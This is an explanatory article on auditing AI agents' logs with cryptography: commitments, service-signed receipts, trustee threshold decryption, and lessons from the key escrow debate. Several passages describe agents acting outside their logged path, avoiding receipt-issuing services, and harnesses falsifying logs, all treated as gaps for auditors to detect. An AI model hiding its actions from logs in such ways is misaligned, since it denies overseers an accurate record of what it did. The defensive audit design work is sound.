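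Zhao illustrates this with an invented company whose agent emails documents. The agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, and all the signatures and hashes are valid, but the company's mail server lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor needs another record to explain the discrepancy.

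An agent's harness is the program that runs it, calls its tools and usually writes its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave one real harness a hash chain and then made it falsify its own log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified every time, but a separate log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsifications.

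That test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they finalized their checking rules before collecting the records, then altered 66 of the records. Comparing the two logs revealed 64 of the alterations and produced no false reports of added or changed text in 84 unaltered records.

Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs, the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted tool calls the model had made. When the model made several tool calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

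### A second record without a second copy of the data

The outside log in these experiments stored every message between the harness and the model. At the clinic, such a log would contain another full copy of the patients' symptoms and test results. The model provider's copy can provide a further check. Dai and colleagues found that all 708 calls they retrieved from one provider matched their outside log exactly. But a clinic with a zero-retention contract would have no provider copy to compare.

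For payments, commitments could provide the second record without exposing the amounts. Suppose the booking service gives the auditor its own commitment to each deposit, C′ = 180G + r′H, under a random booking number. The clinic's log contains C = 180G + rH under the same number. Subtracting one from the other gives:

C − C′ = (r − r′)H

The amounts cancel out. After the auditor has received C′, the service can safely tell the clinic r′, and the clinic can give the auditor the difference r − r′. The auditor multiplies H by that number and checks that the result equals the difference between the two commitments. If the clinic had committed to 150 euros, −30G would remain and the clinic couldn't find a number that passed the check.

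If the booking service supplied 40 commitments and the clinic only 37, the auditor would know that three deposits were missing and what their booking numbers were. The auditor would learn how many deposits the clinic paid, but not the amounts or the patients' names. The comparison would not detect a deposit that the agent paid through another service.

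## Sealing records and opening them only in a dispute

Matching commitments can confirm the amounts in the clinic's log, but some disputes can be settled only by reading the text. If a patient complains that the booking agent sent the oncologist somebody else's test result, someone has to read the email. The clinic can prepare by sealing each record, which means encrypting it when the agent acts and decrypting it only if a dispute arises. How private the records stay then depends largely on who holds the key.

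### Receipts from the service the agent called

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the key to the agent's owner but leaves the writing of the record to somebody else. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives the agent's request issues a receipt for it. At the clinic, it would work like this:

1. The agent shows the booking service a token, a digital pass that authorises it to act for the clinic. The token contains the clinic's public encryption key under the issuer's signature, so the agent can't substitute another key.
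2. The booking service handles the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt to the clinic's key, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log.
4. The clinic later finds its receipts by the hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

Sello has four defining properties. The receiving service signs the receipt, and only the agent's owner can decrypt it. The receipt goes into a public Merkle log that independent witnesses also sign, and the owner can find it there without the agent's help. Figuera compared seven similar systems and found none with all four.

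A receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop, the service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and the owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check it, not counting the time to send it to a real log. Receipts are this small because they contain only hashes of the input and output, so someone must still keep the originals.

The log still shows, unencrypted, which service signed each receipt and the hash of the agent's token. Every service the agent calls receives the token and can compute that hash, so the booking service could look up which other services the clinic's agent uses. A separate token for each service would prevent this.

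Figuera also lists several gaps:

- **Suppressed receipts:** an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and its owner can't distinguish this from inactivity. No service had adopted Sello when Figuera wrote in May 2026.
- **Collusion:** a service can sign a false receipt to help whoever runs the agent, or issue a second receipt for an old action.
- **Withheld results:** the log's operator can return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten will pass every check.
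- **A lost key:** if the owner loses the private key, all past receipts become unreadable.

Losing the key matters most in a dispute, because the clinic, as the owner, could claim to have lost it or refuse to decrypt a damaging receipt. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt to a regulator, who could then open it without the clinic's cooperation. But the regulator could also read every receipt that isn't in dispute, without asking anyone.

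### Opening a record with several trustees

Trustees offer a compromise between these two arrangements. Each holds a share of the decryption key, and a set number of them must cooperate to open a record. With five trustees, three of whom must agree, the clinic's log could work as follows:

1. The trustees create a key pair together. Everyone learns the public key, and each trustee receives one share of the private key.
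2. Whenever the agent acts, software computes a commitment to the record. It then encrypts the record and the commitment's random value under the trustees' public key.
3. The software publishes the commitment in an append-only log.
4. A patient claims that the agent sent the wrong test result on 14 September and identifies the entry.
5. Each trustee checks the claim against rules that the parties agreed beforehand.
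6. If at least three approve, they decrypt that entry and no others.
7. They recompute the commitment from the decrypted record and random value, and compare it with the published one.
8. They log the opening, including who asked for it, on what grounds and which trustees approved.

The clinic can no longer stop a record from being opened, and no trustee can read one alone. However, three trustees acting together can open any record in secret, and if three lose their shares or refuse to help, nobody can open the records.

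### Splitting a secret

The usual way to divide a key is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the secret in the equation of a curve. With a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, where the slope, 3, is chosen at random and every result is the remainder after division by 11.

| Trustee | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
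| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 5 |

The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and any two points determine the line. Trustees 1 and 2 calculate 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, then subtract 11 to get 7. Trustees 2 and 3 calculate 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, then add 11 to get 7. The shares of trustees 1 and 3 differ by −5, and adding 11 turns this into 6. Dividing by the two steps between them gives a slope of 3, so the secret is 10 − 3 = 7.

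One share reveals nothing about the secret, no matter how much computing power its holder has. Trustee 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, and for every possible secret from 0 to 10 there is exactly one slope that makes this true. For a threshold of three, the equation also needs an x² term, so that two points no longer determine the curve.

### Decrypting without assembling the key

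If the trustees recovered the 7 to open one record, anyone who saw the number could open all the others. Threshold decryption avoids this because each trustee applies a share to the encrypted record and passes on only the result.

The numbers from Schnorr's proof in the previous section can illustrate this. The private key is 7 and the public key is 13. All results below are again remainders after division by 23, except the shares, which are remainders after division by 11 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.

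To seal a record, the software picks a random number, say 4. It stores 2⁴ = 16 beside the record, then raises the public key, 13, to the same power and divides the result by 23, which leaves a remainder of 18. It derives the record's encryption key from 18 and then deletes both the 4 and the 18. Someone who knew the private key, 7, could recover the 18 by dividing 16⁷ by 23 and taking the remainder.

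Trustees 1 and 2 can recover it without knowing the private key:

- Trustee 1 raises 16 to the power of 10 and gets 13.
- Trustee 2 raises 16 to the power of 2 and gets 3.
- They combine the results as 13² ÷ 3. The square of 13 leaves 8. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 8 here, because 3 × 8 = 24 leaves 1. The answer is 8 × 8 = 64, which leaves 18.

This is the earlier calculation, 2 × 10 − 2, done in the exponents. The 7 never appears, and the trustees' results, 13 and 3, don't open a record sealed with a different random number, so the trustees can open the disputed email and leave the rest of the log sealed.

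The trustees can also create the key without anyone knowing it. Each picks a random line and sends each of the others their point on it. If the three lines are 2 + x, 4 + 5x and 1 + 8x, they add up to 7 + 3x, because the x coefficients add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. Trustee 1 adds its points, 3, 9 and 9, to get 21, which leaves a remainder of 10, and that is its share. No trustee sees all three lines, so none can work out the total.

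### Regulators as trustees for payments

*Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for payments between blockchains. The payer encrypts the details to a group of regulators and publishes the encrypted text with a zero-knowledge proof that the payment meets certain rules. With five regulators and a threshold of three, decryption took 190 milliseconds on average and succeeded in all 30 trials. Nearly all of that time went on exchanging the regulators' results, since combining them took about 0.01 milliseconds.

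The measurements come from a simulator, with neither the special hardware that the design requires for storing shares nor a real network between regulators. The exact speed hardly matters, though, because trustees would need hours or days to consider a claim.

A more serious problem is that nobody checks what the payer has encrypted. As Li and colleagues describe the system, the proof covers the payment details and the commitment to them, but not the encrypted text. A dishonest payer could encrypt nonsense, and the regulators would notice only when they tried to open it. The clinic could likewise encrypt nonsense in place of an embarrassing email.

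The booking service could seal its own copy of the requests and replies instead. A zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text matches the commitment would also work, but would take more computation. The clinic's contracts should at least say that an unreadable record counts against the clinic.

Someone could also guess the payment details and check the guess against the public commitment, because Li and colleagues describe the commitment as a hash of those details and mention no random value.

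### Sealed surveillance orders in US courts

US courts already keep large numbers of sealed records. Federal judges order technology companies to give investigators data about their users, and often seal the orders and forbid the companies from telling the users. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, concerning 57,392 accounts. The seals should be temporary, but Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, found that courts forget about many of these orders, which then stay secret indefinitely.

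*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a public ledger for sealed court orders. A judge who issues an order publishes the date the seal expires and a cryptographic commitment to the order. The investigating agency publishes a commitment to its data request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Once the seal expires, anyone can ask for the order and check it against the commitment.

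The public expiry date is the feature most worth copying for agent logs, because outsiders can notice an overdue seal without knowing what it covers. The proofs guard against forged orders. In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested on accusations of forging judges' signatures to keep a wiretap running for about a year. Under this system, a forged order would have had no commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

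Each proof was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create. If naming the exact order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that its request matches one of 1,000 recent orders. That proof took about a third of a second to verify.

The judges can also publish totals without revealing their individual figures. Each judge splits a figure into 12 shares and sends one to each of 12 federal appeals courts, which jointly compute the sum. The figures stay secret as long as one of those courts is honest. Adding up the figures of 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds once the shares had arrived. Trustees who serve many clinics could use this method to publish how many records they open each year without identifying the clinics.

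The appeals courts hold shares only of the statistics, so they can't open a sealed order. Opening it depends on the people who handled it. The judge keeps the order and the random value behind its commitment, and can share both with the agency, which needs the value for its proof. If the judge and the agency lost or withheld them, no independent trustee could open the order. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that an agency and a company could agree to publish nothing. The ledger would show no trace, and a judge would have to ask for the missing paperwork if the data later became evidence in court. A clinic and a booking service could hide a payment the same way.

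### Choosing trustees

The regulators in Li and colleagues' design are a financial intelligence unit, a financial supervisor, an industry body, foreign regulators, and a judicial department that includes police and prosecutors. None of them represents the person whose data is sealed. Several may answer to the same government, and the police can ask for a record while also holding a share.

Trustees protect people better if they would not all agree to an improper request. The clinic might choose a patients' organisation, a medical association, its insurer, a consumer body and a notary. The insurer would want to see evidence against a false claim, while the patients' organisation would object to an unnecessary search. A government would also find it harder to compel trustees in several countries, but so would a court with a legitimate request.

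The threshold determines whether secret openings or failed openings are the greater risk. The table assumes that each trustee has a 5% chance of being unavailable when needed and, separately, a 5% chance of being willing to open records improperly.

| Arrangement | Chance that a proper opening fails | Chance that enough trustees would collude |
|---|---|---|
| One key holder | 5% | 5% |
| All 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
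| Any 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The figures also assume that trustees fail independently, which is optimistic. Five trustees who use the same software could all lose their shares through one fault, and three in the same country could receive the same secret order.

Even experts can choose the wrong threshold. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, gave three trustees the keys to its 2025 election and required all three to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude (announcement reproduced in Gutmann, 2025, *When your security is too secure*). One trustee lost a key, and nobody could read the result. The association decided to repeat the vote with a threshold of two (Schneier on Security, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The clinic could not repeat last September's emails,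 so it should have the trustees regularly test their shares on a harmless record.

### What counts as a dispute

Cryptography can require a set number of trustees to take part in opening a record, but it can't ensure that their reasons are valid. Li and colleagues say their protocol doesn't check whether the legal conditions for an opening are met, and leave this to the regulators' own procedures. The cryptography also doesn't force anyone to log an opening, so three regulators could exchange their results privately and leave no trace.

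Software can check whether a condition for opening records has been met if that only requires counting. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) describes a system in which people privately sign a controversial statement, and an administrator publishes their names only if, say, 200 sign. Cashman's closest precedent is the information escrow, which stores allegations and releases them once others corroborate them. The clinic could use a similar rule, with three complaints about the same agent triggering a review. But a single patient may have a good claim, and three people may coordinate false ones, so somebody still has to judge the complaints.

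A workable rule would require the claimant to show a connection to a particular entry and provide some evidence of a problem, such as a letter from the oncologist about the wrong patient. The trustees should also ask whether less revealing evidence would settle the dispute.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) proposes preserving a bundle of evidence for each message between organisations' agents. A reviewer can check who signed the message, whether it is in the log and, where the agreed policy requires it, whether the sender had authority to act. If the specialist denied that the clinic's agent was authorised to book, this evidence might settle the question while the agent's full record stayed sealed.

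Alshammari and Bahsi accept only a receipt signed by the recipient as evidence that a message arrived, not a log entry. Even a valid bundle doesn't show that the agent made the right decision. In a test with invented healthcare cases, their software rejected all 17 defective examples. They advise keeping old public keys, records of cancelled keys and the policy in force at the time, because a reviewer may need them long after the original systems are gone.

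If a patient and the clinic disagree about whether the rule has been met, the trustees must decide by a deadline and give reasons if they refuse. Otherwise they could block a claim by not replying. The patient should be able to challenge a refusal in court. The clinic should be able to object before the trustees open the records, because nobody can make them forget what they have read.

### How openings become routine

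A system built for rare disputes can gradually turn into ordinary monitoring. Li and colleagues' list of permitted reasons for opening records already includes the financial supervisor's regular inspections and spot checks. Spot checks are reasonable, since they could reveal nonsense in the sealed records before anyone needs them. But people whose payment records are sealed under these rules can't assume that regulators will look only when something has gone wrong.

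Opening one record can also lead to opening others. Trustees who open one email may want the agent's previous ten steps to understand it, and those steps may concern other patients. The trustees should approve each additional entry separately. If the clinic has encrypted every field individually, they can also open the attachment name without the symptoms.

If the rules for opening records change but the key stays the same, any new reason for opening records applies to all the old ones too. The trustees can limit this by creating a new key every month and destroying their shares of each old key once the time for claims has passed, which is a form of crypto-erasure. If any three of the five shares can open a month's records, at least three trustees must destroy theirs for the erasure to work.

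Publishing the number of openings would help outsiders notice a gradual increase. For each decision, the trustees could also publish a commitment with an expiry date, as the judges would in Frankle and colleagues' system. A patient whose record they opened during a confidential investigation would then have a date by which to expect an explanation.

### Encrypted records that outlast their encryption

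A patient may have three years to bring a claim, but the test result could remain sensitive for decades. Anyone can copy encrypted text from a public ledger and keep it until the encryption fails. They could then read it even if the trustees had behaved carefully and destroyed their shares.

Both designs are exposed to this. Sello uses X25519, an elliptic-curve method, and Li and colleagues use a related one. Both methods depend on it being hard to compute a private key from its public key, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do that.

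AI has made the timing less predictable. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so the clinic can't tell whether its own encryption is affected. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

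Three days before, the US National Security Agency had warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* calls this "harvest now, decrypt later". Attackers usually have to intercept or steal the data first, but they could copy sealed records directly from a public ledger.

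Post-quantum encryption is the better choice for new records, but it doesn't guarantee permanent secrecy either. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published research on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the company found no practical way to break them but had become somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Experts advised organisations to keep switching to post-quantum encryption, to consider combining several kinds of encryption, and to make their systems easy to update. But updating protects only future records, because the clinic can't re-encrypt a copy on a stranger's disk.

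The switch is also harder for trustees than for an ordinary website, because the method of combining powers doesn't carry over directly to ML-KEM, the main post-quantum standard for exchanging keys. A simpler design would generate a new key for each record, split it into five shares, and encrypt each share to one trustee with ML-KEM. To open a record, three trustees would have to assemble its key, but that key would open only that record. With the middle-sized version of ML-KEM, this adds about 5.4 kilobytes per record, or 2 gigabytes a year for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day.

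A safer approach is to publish no encrypted text. Frankle and colleagues used SHA-256 in their prototype but recommend perfectly hiding commitments for especially sensitive records, because no future computer could extract anything from the commitments. The clinic could put only such a commitment on the ledger and keep the encrypted record in ordinary storage, where the clinic can delete it.

However, a perfectly hiding commitment may stop being reliable evidence. Someone who could break the mathematics behind a Pedersen commitment could open it to a different amount, making a deposit of 300 euros look like 150. For the clinic, this is better than a loss of secrecy, because the commitment has to remain trustworthy only until the time for claims has passed, while the patient may need secrecy for life.

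A broken signature method is also easier to recover from than broken encryption. Under Sello, whether to trust a receipt signed with a cancelled key depends on when the public log recorded it, not on the date the service wrote on it. If a signature method failed in 2035, a reader could use the same rule to keep trusting receipts logged before then, provided the log was still secure.

Keeping the encrypted record off the ledger brings back the risk that its custodian will lose or withhold it. The clinic and the booking service could each store a copy, since they would rarely both benefit from its disappearance. Both would have to delete their copies when the time for claims ended. The trustees should not store copies, because any three of them could then read the records without asking anyone for the encrypted text.

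## What the key escrow debate shows about sealed agent logs

Letting trustees decrypt a sealed log is a form of key escrow, in which a third party keeps decryption keys for authorised access. Governments have wanted key escrow for phone calls and messages since the early 1990s, and most cryptographers who studied their plans opposed them. Sealed agent logs differ from those plans in important ways, but some of the same objections apply.

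### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let police with a wiretap order decrypt them. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented it as a voluntary way to protect private calls and business secrets without shielding criminals. Manufacturers had a reason to cooperate. US law treated encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, and Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that Clipper offered them strong encryption they could sell abroad.

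Each chip had a serial number and a secret unit key, and two escrow agencies each stored one share of that key. A wiretap would have worked like this:

1. The two phones agreed on a fresh session key and used it to encrypt the call.
2. Each chip also sent the session key, encrypted under its unit key, in a block of data that contained its serial number. A key common to all the chips encrypted the whole block.
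3. Police recorded the call and the block, decrypted the block with the common key, and gave the serial number to both agencies.
4. Each agency returned its share. Police combined the shares into the unit key, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

Once police had combined the shares into the whole unit key, they could decrypt any call they had recorded from that phone, whether or not the court order covered it. The clinic's trustees avoid this by decrypting one entry without assembling the key.

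In February 1994 the White House named the two escrow agents, the standards institute NIST and a division of the Treasury. Both were part of the executive branch, as were the federal investigators who would ask for keys.

### Why Clipper failed

A Clipper chip would decrypt a call only after receiving a valid-looking block of data, which was meant to give police access. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that the validity check was too weak. A user could make the other chip accept a block that was useless to police and still have the strong encryption. NIST (1994) replied that the technology met its basic aim of giving users secure communications without blocking lawful wiretaps. That was true of people who used the chip as sold, but careful criminals, whose calls police most needed to hear, could exploit the flaw.

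Sealed logs have this weakness too if the clinic encrypts its own records, because investigators then depend on data prepared by the party under investigation.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. The growing database of keys would have attracted thieves, and the system needed special hardware just as encryption software was becoming almost free. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around Clipper, a telephone device that cost over $1,000. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the proposal was dead by 1996. The government promoted similar schemes under the name "key recovery" for a few more years, then relaxed its export rules.

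### Two expert reports on exceptional access

*The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), an update of a 1997 analysis, examines governments' requirements for key recovery rather than any one design. Governments wanted access to all encrypted data, without the user's knowledge and within two hours at any time of day. A business that loses the key to its own archive can usually wait until morning to get the data back, and it has no reason to hide the recovery from its staff.

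In their 1998 report, Abelson and colleagues wrote that it isn't difficult to build a small system that recovers keys under an access policy, and that many organisations already had such arrangements. But they considered the scale of the government plans unmanageable. More than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies might request keys, and for each request a recovery agent would have to quickly check the officer, the court order and the target.

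Many of the same experts returned to the subject after FBI Director James Comey and British Prime Minister David Cameron called for access to encrypted data. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, concluded that mandatory access would do even more damage than in the 1990s. They gave four main reasons:

- **Complexity:** hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test access features, and any of these could create a new vulnerability. The secrecy of the access would make testing harder.
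- **Concentrated targets:** anyone who stole the access keys could read everything those keys opened. Engineers would normally split such valuable keys or store them offline, but police wanted access too quickly for that.
- **Loss of forward secrecy:** modern messaging systems delete each key after use, so a thief who breaks in today can't read yesterday's messages. Escrow has to preserve a way to read them.
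- **Conflicting jurisdictions:** if people in China use a British company's app, China may demand the same access as Britain. It is hard to imagine an escrow agent that both governments would trust.

They also warned that many systems use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove who sent it, so a third party with that key could forge messages as well as read them.

### The case for access

Police and governments argue that encryption makes valid court orders worthless. Comey said that the FBI wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, not a secret back door. Cameron said that Britain should not allow any means of communication that the state could not read even with a signed warrant. IACP (2018), a report from the international police chiefs' association, uses the police term for this problem, "Going Dark". *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption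 notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different".

The clinic's patient could similarly argue that the right to complain is of little use if the agent sent the test result to a stranger and nobody can decrypt the email.

Past police forecasts were too pessimistic. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, which did not happen. Blaze reports that police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 US wiretap cases in 2010, and that it never kept them from getting the evidence. But the 2010 figures predate the widespread use of encrypted messaging apps. They also exclude locked phones and any wiretaps that police didn't request because they expected to hear nothing useful.

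### Abuse-resistant access systems

Some cryptographers have tried to design access that can't remain secret. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) starts from the problem that someone who steals a decryption key from an ordinary escrow system can read messages without leaving a trace, whereas a thief who steals a signing key leaves forged signatures that somebody may notice.

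In their design, police need a judge to approve a warrant and must then activate it on a public ledger. They publish a proof that the warrant satisfies a policy agreed in advance, such as a limit on the number of targets, along with any information about the warrant that the rules make public. Police can then decrypt only messages within the warrant's scope. The mathematics enforces these conditions, so a corrupt official can't skip the publication.

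Limiting police to messages covered by a warrant is easier for future messages than for past ones. For future messages, the sender's software reads the latest police entry on the ledger and encrypts each message twice, once for the recipient and once in a form that police can open only if an active warrant covers it. For past messages, the software has to encrypt before anyone knows whether there will be an investigation. Green and colleagues prove that any system of their kind for past messages would require some form of extractable witness encryption, which was largely theoretical when they wrote. It lets anyone decrypt the data if they can prove that a chosen condition holds.

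Opening a sealed log always means reading past records, because nobody knows in September which email will cause a dispute in March. The clinic therefore can't easily get a mathematical guarantee that every opening leaves a public trace, so it has to rely on the trustees to record what they open.

Earlier researchers proposed making every decryption expensive, so that police could afford a few but not mass surveillance. Green and colleagues doubt that police would accept the cost. The proposal might suit an agent log better, because disputes are rare. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day produces about 1.1 million records in three years. If opening one record required 1,000 euros of computing, the clinic could afford it for a serious complaint, but reading the whole log would cost over a billion euros. The protection would weaken as computing became cheaper.

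Kaptchuk's *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* describes warrants, detectable abuse, public limits and cryptographic enforcement as only minimum requirements. A system that met all four would expose abuse, but abuse would still be possible.

### Breaches of lawful-access systems

Attackers have already used wiretapping systems to spy on the people those systems were supposed to protect. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown eavesdroppers listened to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Abelson and colleagues explain that the eavesdroppers used the lawful-access interface of a telephone switch at Vodafone Greece. When the US National Security Agency tested switches with government-required wiretapping functions, it found security problems in every one.

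More recently, Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, broke into several US telecom companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

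Both cases show that access systems attract capable attackers, but neither involved escrowed encryption keys, so they can't show how often such keys would leak. Attackers also seek lists of surveillance targets, as when Chinese agents broke into Google's database of them. The trustees' register of openings would also need protection, since it would show which patients had complained and about what.

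### The UK and EU disputes in late 2026

Britain's main dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting in Apple's iCloud storage service. The setting keeps the keys to backups, photos and other data on the user's devices, so Apple can't decrypt the data even with a warrant. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering it to new users in the UK, after the government issued a technical capability notice, which ordered Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators.

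According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, an earlier notice could have affected users outside Britain, and the UK government withdrew it after objections from Washington. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* records that the Financial Times reported a second notice, for British users only, in October 2025. Apple's first legal challenge ended soon afterwards, and the company filed another in July 2026.

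On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance, confirmed that the UK government had given Apple a technical capability notice. Officials had refused to confirm this for almost two years. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties aim for a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple questions whether the law lets the government regulate the security services a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires.

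The EU's plans are less advanced. The European Commission's security strategy of April 2025 called for ways to give police lawful access to encrypted data, as PC Format's *Unia Europejska* (2025) reports. The Commission's later roadmap on access to data sets out future work but doesn't itself require companies to keep keys. In September 2026, the Joint Research Centre's *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement* (2026) presented an assessment, carried out with Europol, of technologies including encrypted computing.

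A separate EU proposal against child abuse material could avoid the need for keys through client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on the user's device before encrypting or after decrypting them. Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?* reports that 629 experts oppose extending scanning to encrypted messages. The European Parliament wants to limit scanning to suspects identified by a judge and to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages, but it has not reached a compromise with national governments. A similar scanning requirement for agent logs would bypass the trustees, because the software that seals a record has to read it first.

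### Escrowed communications and sealed logs compared

| Question | Escrowed communications | The clinic's sealed log |
|---|---|---|
| Who consented? | Users who chose the product, or nobody if the law required it | The clinic, but usually not the patient or the receptionist |
| Whose words are they? | Those of people talking to each other | Mostly a record of the agent's actions, but with the patient's symptoms and the receptionist's requests |
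| Would the record exist anyway? | Usually not, once a call ends | Often, in readable form |
| How many keys? | Hundreds of billions of session keys, by a 1998 estimate | One a month |
| How often would anyone open it? | Whenever one of thousands of agencies asked | In a few disputes, after days of review |
| Who gains from abuse? | Spies, criminals and governments | Competitors, insurers, employers and blackmailers, and spies if a patient is important |

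Whether sealing a log improves security depends mostly on whether the record would exist anyway. Critics of key escrow compare it with encryption that no outsider can open, so they count any third-party access as a loss of security. A clinic that already keeps a readable log gains security by sealing it, because staff and thieves can no longer read it on their own. But if the clinic would otherwise have deleted the email's body, keeping a sealed copy adds a risk, so sealing is a poor reason to keep more text.

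The answers to the questions about consent and speech also depend on the kind of agent. A booking agent's log mostly records clinic business, but the log of a personal agent that reads someone's email all day is closer to a diary. The objections to escrowing private conversations apply to that log almost unchanged.

### Objections that weaken

The objection about fast access mostly disappears, because trustees who have a week to consider a complaint can keep their shares offline, even in a bank's safe deposit box. They can also tell the clinic and the patient before opening anything. In 1998, Abelson and colleagues called the key owner's vigilance the first line of defence, which secret police access would have removed.

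Losing forward secrecy matters less for a log, which exists so that someone can read it later, but it still matters for the email recorded there. The agent may send the email over a connection that deletes its keys within seconds, while the log preserves the text for three years. In their 2015 report, Abelson and colleagues observed that if police want to look back one year, a year of data is at risk. Likewise, if the clinic wants to look back over its claims period, all the data from that period is at risk. Monthly keys don't limit the damage if the trustees store all 36 months' key shares in one place.

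Forgery is also easier to prevent. Trustees who decrypt an email can't replace it with another, because the append-only log holds a commitment to the email's original text. They should never receive the clinic's signing keys, since no dispute requires them to sign anything on the clinic's behalf.

Conflicting jurisdictions are a serious problem for a provider whose agents serve customers in a hundred countries, but a minor one for a clinic whose patients, trustees and courts are all in the same country.

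### Objections that apply in full

Insiders can abuse a sealed log just as they can abuse escrowed messages, since three colluding trustees who obtain the encrypted records can open them in secret.

Complexity is also hard to avoid. The clinic needs software to create keys, seal records, check claims, combine the trustees' results and destroy old shares. A mistake in any of these steps could expose the log or make it unreadable. Abelson and colleagues noted in 1998 that researchers had found weaknesses in most key recovery proposals after their first implementation, including the National Security Agency's.

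The trustees could also become a concentrated target if many deployers used the same ones. One clinic's five trustees protect something of limited value, but clinics would probably hire a handful of specialist firms, because few patients' organisations or notaries would want to run cryptographic software. If 10,000 deployers with agents as busy as the one above used the same five firms, three of those firms could together open 11 billion records. Separate keys for each deployer would help against the theft of one key, but not against someone who controlled three firms' systems. A firm could also go bankrupt or be bought by a clinic's competitor while it still held a share of that clinic's key.

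### If the state can compel the trustees

A government order could bring back the features of key escrow that a sealed log was meant to avoid. If it barred the trustees from telling anyone about the access, the access would be secret. If it required them to respond within two hours, they would need to keep their key shares online. If it covered every client, a system meant for resolving disputes would be used for surveillance.

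British law shows how this might happen. A technical capability notice can compel a company to change its service, according to Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, and the company generally may not confirm that it received one. It is unclear whether the law would cover a firm that only held shares of log keys. If it did, or if another country passed a broader law, the firm might have to stop destroying old shares. The trustees might also have to leave secret openings out of their published count, which would make it misleading.

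If police compelled the trustees to help decrypt a sealed log, the patient would not necessarily be worse off than with a readable log, which police can already demand from the clinic. The important difference is that the clinic might not know about a demand made to the trustees. If the trustees hold no copies of the encrypted records, police still have to ask the clinic for them, although police could order the clinic not to disclose the request.

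If no more than two of the five trustees are in any one country, no single government can compel enough of them within its own borders. But governments can cooperate or claim powers abroad. TechRadar's *Digital rights advocates urge EU to step in and save encryption* reports that critics warn Canada's Bill C-22 would let a minister secretly order a European company to weaken its products.

None of these measures protects against an order to the company that supplies the sealing software. Such an order could require the company to encrypt every record to an extra key held by the police, who could then read the records without asking the trustees. An independent expert could check the software for this change if the supplier allowed inspection.

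Apple responded to its order by withdrawing a feature. A deployer of a high-risk agent could similarly stop sealing its log, but it couldn't stop logging once the AI Act's duties begin. For most systems, it could still decide how much of the text to record.
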